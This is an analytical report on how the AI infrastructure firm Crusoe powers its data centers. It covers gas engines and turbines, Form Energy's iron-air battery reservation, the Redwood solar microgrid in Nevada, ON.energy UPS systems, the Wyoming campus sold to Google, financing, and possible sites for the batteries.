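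Minnesota's 2040 law makes carbon-free capacity valuable to Xcel, whereas Crusoe could use gas in places without such a law. Xcel can also use the battery for any customer on its grid, which gives it more chances to benefit than Crusoe would have at one site. Crusoe could get some of these advantages if a utility owned the batteries or paid for their capacity, but it would then face the kind of review that Google's project is going through.

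Ellison's question about the end of the contract largely applies to Crusoe too. If a tenant signs a 15-year lease and the batteries last 20 years, someone has to pay for the last five. Xcel may be able to charge its other customers, but Crusoe would have to find a new tenant, sell the capacity or take the loss. Crusoe would also need a plan in case the batteries fail early, since a refund from Form would not keep the computers running at a site with no spare grid power or other power plants.

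## Crusoe's other power contracts

Crusoe has arranged far more gas-fired power than multi-day storage. According to Latitude Media, it lined up 5 GW of gas turbines around 2024, before the current shortage. In June 2026 it signed with Bergen Engines, which makes large gas-fired piston engines. Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026) describes a contract for 27 engines of 12.5 MW and 20 of 5 MW, totaling about 438 MW. A letter of intent, which is usually much easier to abandon than a contract, covers another 310 MW. Bergen will deliver the engines to several Crusoe sites through 2027, and Crusoe plans to run them around the clock.

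In July, Crusoe announced a 5 GW deal for uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) from ON.energy, which builds battery systems. UPS keep computers running when the incoming power falters. They don't generate electricity, so they don't add to the 5 GW of generating capacity from the turbines. *Latham Advises Crusoe on Partnership With ON.energy to Power AI infrastructure* (2026), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Crusoe, says commissioning will start in 2026 and continue into 2027.

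Crusoe announced two smaller projects the same month. Patel (2026) reports in *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration* that Crusoe and the reactor developer Aalo Atomics plan to pair nuclear power with an AI data center at Idaho National Laboratory. In Snyder, Texas, the storage company Energy Vault has started building a self-powered campus for Crusoe's cloud business, according to POWER Magazine's *Energy Vault Breaks Ground on AI Campus in Texas* (2026).

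| Supplier | Date | Size | Type | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine makers | About 2024 | 5 GW | Gas generation | "Lined up"; terms not public |
| Redwood Materials | June 2025 | 12 MW / 63 MWh | Solar and used car batteries | Operating |
| Form Energy | March 2026 | 120 MW / 12 GWh | Multi-day storage | Reserved; no purchase announced |
| Bergen Engines | June 2026 | 438 MW | Gas generation | Contract |
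| Bergen Engines | June 2026 | 310 MW | Gas generation | Letter of intent |
| ON.energy | July 2026 | 5 GW | Backup and smoothing | Announced partnership |
| Energy Vault | July 2026 | One campus | Site with power | Under construction |
| Aalo Atomics | July 2026 | One demonstration | Nuclear generation | Planned for 2027 |

The turbines and the contracted Bergen engines together have about 45 times the power capacity of Form's batteries, and they run all year. A single 12.5 MW engine running nonstop would produce about 110 GWh a year, roughly what all of Form's batteries would deliver in nine full discharges. Form expects 8 to 13 full discharges a year.

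Form's share of Crusoe's business is similarly small. Crusoe (2026) said in June that it had 4.9 GW of AI capacity under contract, counting both data centers for other companies and its own cloud service. Form's 120 MW is about 2.4% of that, and 2% of the 6 GW that Crusoe claimed by November. It is less than 0.3% of the 45 GW pipeline, but the pipeline is a poor basis for comparison because the June figure, more than 40 GW, included sites where Crusoe was still negotiating with tenants.

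On paper, Crusoe's gas equipment could have powered every data center it had under contract in June without Form's batteries. Some of those data centers will use the grid, though, a gas plant needs spare machines, and Crusoe hasn't published which sites will get the turbines. Still, with this much gas capacity, Crusoe can treat the batteries as an experiment, and most of its business should be unaffected if they arrive two years late.

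### Why gas comes first

Cavness told the Houston audience that gas turbines are the quickest way to power very large data centers for now, because they have a "mature supply chain of turbines and the fuel itself". Grid connections can take much longer, up to ten years in some places, according to *Recent AI data centre BESS technology and deployment partnerships* (Critchley, 2026).

Cavness gave emissions and permitting as the reasons to look beyond gas. He wants Crusoe to be able to expand in several directions, including geothermal, renewables with storage, nuclear and even computing in orbit. He spoke on the day Crusoe announced two battery deals, so he had good reason to stress the alternatives. Crusoe's next large generation deal, ten weeks later, was for the Bergen engines. That fits what he said about the near term and suggests that Crusoe doesn't yet see batteries as a replacement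 for gas.

### The Nevada microgrid

Crusoe has run data centers mainly on batteries in only one place, the campus of Redwood Materials in Sparks, Nevada. Redwood recycles electric car batteries, and many of the packs it receives still hold most of their original capacity. It wires those packs together for storage instead of dismantling them.

The site opened in June 2025, and Redwood Materials says it took just under four months to build. Solar panels cover 20 acres and the battery packs about five, according to *Powering AI's future* (Cavness, 2025). During the day, the panels run the computers and charge the packs, which take over after sunset. The packs come from different cars and use different chemistries, so Redwood's control system manages them as one battery. The original data center had 2,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood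 Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025). Crusoe housed them in four of its Spark units, prefabricated data centers that it can move by truck.

At first Redwood propped the packs on cinder blocks in a field. Spector reported that it now stands them upright in metal racks to save space. The safety laboratory UL Solutions fire-tested the system in March 2026. Redwood's head of product safety said that fire didn't spread from pack to pack, and that when testers filled a pack with explosive gas and lit it, the pack vented the gas safely.

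#### 99.2% and 99.9%

Crusoe reported that the microgrid had been available 99.2% of the time over seven months. With the public grid as backup, Crusoe's cloud service maintained 99.9%. Over a full year, those figures would mean:

- 99.2%: about 70 hours of downtime
- 99.9%: about 9 hours

Spector called 99.2% commendable for a microgrid powered only by solar panels, but below the usual standard for AI computing. The harm depends on how the 70 hours are spread. When a company trains a large AI model, thousands of chips work in step, and a power cut stops them all. They restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat whatever they had done since. If each cut added an hour of repeated work and restarting, one 70-hour outage would lose 71 hours, while seventy one-hour outages would lose 140. Customers using a finished model notice even a short cut, unless another site can take over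 their requests.

If computing is worth $2,000 per megawatt-hour, as assumed earlier, the 61-hour difference between the two figures would be worth almost $15 million a year at a 120 MW data center. That excludes repeated work and any penalties owed to customers.

Factors other than power supply probably limit the 99.9% figure. If the microgrid fails 0.8% of the time and the public grid 0.1%, and their failures are unrelated, both would be down together for only about four minutes a year. The rest of the nine hours of yearly downtime that 99.9% allows would have to come from problems with cooling, networks, software or the switch from one supply to the other, for example. Crusoe may also have rounded the figure or measured it across its whole cloud service.

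This arithmetic is encouraging for Form, whose claim of more than 90% availability looks low next to 99.2%. If a data center needed its Form batteries for 80 hours a year and they were unavailable for a tenth of that time, it would lose power for eight hours a year and have it just over 99.9% of the time. But this holds only if the batteries fail independently of the grid. A cold spell that both strained the grid and froze the batteries' water supply would invalidate the calculation.

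#### The expansion to 24 units

Crusoe is adding 20 Spark units to the original four, which will give the site nearly seven times its original computing capacity. pv magazine reports that this will bring the site's demand to 20 MW. The microgrid can supply at most 12 MW, and its 63 MWh of storage would last a little over five hours at that rate.

Accounts of the original demand differ. Latitude Media described a one-megawatt trial, while dividing 20 MW by seven gives about 3 MW. The batteries could have carried 1 MW for about 63 hours or 3 MW for about 21 hours. Either is long enough to last a night, but the batteries can't carry 20 MW overnight.

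The solar panels seem to fall even further short of demand. As a rule of thumb, each megawatt of solar needs five acres, so 20 acres would produce about 4 MW in full sun and average about 1 MW over day and night. That might roughly match a one-megawatt trial, but it is a twentieth of the expanded demand. Redwood's founder, JB Straubel, said that the extra computing would use "the same energy infrastructure", so unless Redwood adds panels, most of the electricity will have to come from the public grid.

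The expansion is therefore good evidence that Crusoe is happy with Redwood's equipment, but it won't show that 24 units can run on solar power and used car batteries alone. The 99.2% result applies to a small load with a battery that was large relative to it. The expansion also provides very little evidence about iron-air cells, because Redwood's packs are lithium-ion. It does show that Crusoe will try an unusual battery on a few megawatts, keep the grid connected, and expand once it has some months of data.

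### Three jobs for batteries at one site

ON.energy's equipment mostly works on a much shorter timescale than Redwood's packs, which power a data center through the night. *ON.Energy and Crusoe partner on UPS technology for US data centres* (Bonner, 2026) describes how thousands of GPUs speed up and slow down together during training, so a site's demand can swing hundreds or thousands of times a day. Those swings can strain equipment on the grid. A fault on the grid can also make the voltage dip and shut down the data center's computers.

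ON.energy puts its batteries between the grid and the data center. The system converts incoming alternating current to direct current, which can charge the batteries, and then back to alternating current for the computers. The batteries absorb swings in the data center's demand and cover dips in the grid's voltage. Crusoe also has to handle sudden changes in demand at sites that generate their own power, so the Bergen engines come with separate equipment to steady them.

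For a 120 MW data center, the amounts of energy involved are very different:

| Event | Example | Energy needed | Suitable battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in computing demand | 60 MW for 10 seconds | 0.17 MWh | UPS |
| Fault, or wait for backup engines | 120 MW for 15 minutes | 30 MWh | UPS |
| Evening peak | 120 MW for 4 hours | 480 MWh | Four-hour lithium-ion |
| Long cold spell | 120 MW for 72 hours | 8,640 MWh | 100-hour iron-air |

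In a long cold spell, all three could work together. The UPS would cover the first dip in voltage. Lithium-ion batteries could then carry the site while the iron-air batteries came up to full power, and help again whenever demand rose above what iron-air could supply. The iron-air batteries would supply most of the energy, discharging steadily for three days. Afterward the operator would recharge the UPS and lithium-ion batteries within hours, in case of another fault, and the iron-air batteries over the following weeks.

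Iron-air would be a bad choice for smoothing the swings in demand. If demand alternated between 60 and 120 MW, a battery that evened it out to 90 MW would deliver about 130 GWh a year. Iron-air, at 40% efficiency, would waste nearly 200 GWh a year, compared with about 23 GWh for lithium-ion at 85%. Form's batteries also use separate air electrodes for charging and discharging, which probably makes it impractical to switch between the two every few seconds.

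The boundary between the UPS and the four-hour battery is less clear. Bonner, citing IEEE Spectrum, says each 3.5 MW ON.energy unit has batteries for up to eight hours of backup. If Crusoe bought the eight-hour version throughout, its 5 GW would store 40 GWh, more than three times the 12 GWh it has reserved from Form. An average of 2.4 hours would be enough to match Form's 12 GWh. Crusoe hasn't announced the duration it chose, and a UPS bought mainly for smoothing could store much less.

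A campus with eight hours of storage would need Form's batteries only in the rare shortages that last longer than that. The ON.energy deal came four months after Form's, so Crusoe may have reserved the iron-air batteries before it knew how much other storage it would have.

### A campus that changed hands

Crusoe's site plans can change faster than a battery factory can deliver. In July 2025, Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass announced a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, that could grow to 10 GW. In June 2026, Crusoe said it had paused construction there at the customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report based on one by Bloomberg.

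A few days later, Collins (2026) reported in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* that the pause followed Crusoe's failure to win customers including Google. *报道：Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*, 杨's Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Google had doubts about the cost and schedule under Crusoe's leadership. Black Hills, the local utility, said the project was not paused and that the utility was working directly with the future customer, with opening planned for early 2028. Crusoe said it had no signed agreement but had reached exclusive talks.

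In November Google bought the site. Crusoe described the sale as the completion of its early work of choosing the site, winning approvals and planning the power supply. That can be partly true, since Crusoe did get the site far enough along for Google to want it. Dunya News' *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe* (2026) says the purchase is part of a planned $17 billion investment. But a developer that hopes to build and run a campus of at least 1.8 GW would be unlikely to choose to sell it before construction was finished.

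The customer also changed at Abilene, where Microsoft took extra capacity that Oracle and OpenAI had turned down, according to ServerNews. In both places the demand for computing remained, but a different company was paying for it and would have to approve the power supply.

If a customer leaves, Crusoe can send Form's batteries elsewhere, but each change can also restart the permits and the design work. Customers also care where their power comes from. According to 杨, Oracle had looked at the Wyoming site before Google did and was skeptical of the power plan, which relied on fuel cells, the grid and gas turbines. A tenant with doubts about that mix might want a lot of evidence before trusting an iron-air battery.

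### Crusoe's money

Crusoe can afford Form's batteries. Atreides Management, Mubadala Capital and Valor Equity Partners led its September 2026 funding round, which valued it at about $30 billion, up from $10 billion in October 2025. Dina reports that Crusoe claims to have contracts worth more than $140 billion in total. Customers have agreed to pay that money over years, and Crusoe has to build the data centers before it can collect most of it. One of the contracts, with the trading firm Jane Street, is worth about $13 billion over five years, according to *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026), from the hedge fund news site HedgeCo.Net.

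In October 2026 Crusoe also announced a $700 million financing facility from Neuberger Specialty Finance to pay for power infrastructure at its data centers. That would more than cover the estimated $400 million for Form's batteries if the lender accepted such a new technology, which is much harder to value and resell than engines and transformers.

HedgeCo.Net also cites an Axios report that Crusoe had met bankers from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley about listing its shares soon. Crusoe does not appear to have set a date by early December. After raising this much privately, it can wait, but waiting would delay the prospectus that might reveal what it owes Form.

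### Where 120 MW could go

Crusoe has not named a site for the batteries, so their location can only be inferred. In June it listed five campuses under contract with large customers: two in Abilene, two elsewhere in Texas and one in Missouri. Form will probably deliver only a few battery blocks in 2027, so the site has to be able to open without them.

Microsoft's campus in Abilene fits the schedule. Sacra says it will have two buildings and its own power plant, and the first building should open in mid-2027. Form's batteries could cover about 13% of the campus's 900 MW if the plant lost some of its engines or turbines for a few days. A spare engine or turbine could do the same job without needing weeks to recharge, so the batteries would be most useful if the gas supply itself failed.

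**Google's campus near Amarillo, Texas**, is a better guess. Crusoe confirmed this autumn that it is the developer. Google has already accepted Form's technology in Minnesota, so it should need less persuading than other tenants, and the Texas Panhandle has plenty of wind to charge the batteries. But Google's doubts about Crusoe's costs in Wyoming suggest it would not welcome an expensive extra.

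Firm capacity may be most useful at the Missouri campus. Utilities there must show that they have enough capacity to meet peak demand plus a reserve, while Texas has no such requirement. A battery that counted toward the reserve could help a utility agree to serve a new data center sooner. Evergy, one of the state's utilities, is following Form's project in Cambridge, but that doesn't mean it serves Crusoe's site or would count much of the battery's capacity toward the requirement.

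Crusoe's smaller Spark sites would suit a trial of Form's batteries. Crusoe is building a factory near Denver that should eventually make up to a gigawatt of Spark units a year, and it plans to truck them to places with spare power. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told the Wall Street Journal that running finished AI models does not need a campus the size of Abilene. Many places probably have 20 MW to spare for all but a few days a year, as in the situation Cavness described. Ten of Form's 2 MW blocks could cover such a site, and Crusoe's whole reservation could cover six. The drawback is that ten blocks would need 10 to 20 acres and a water supply, whereas Crusoe says it can set up Spark units in weeks.

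Crusoe will most likely split the order across sites and install the first few megawatts at one that has a grid connection or gas engines for backup. Putting all 120 MW at one campus would make sense only if a utility agreed to connect that campus earlier in return.
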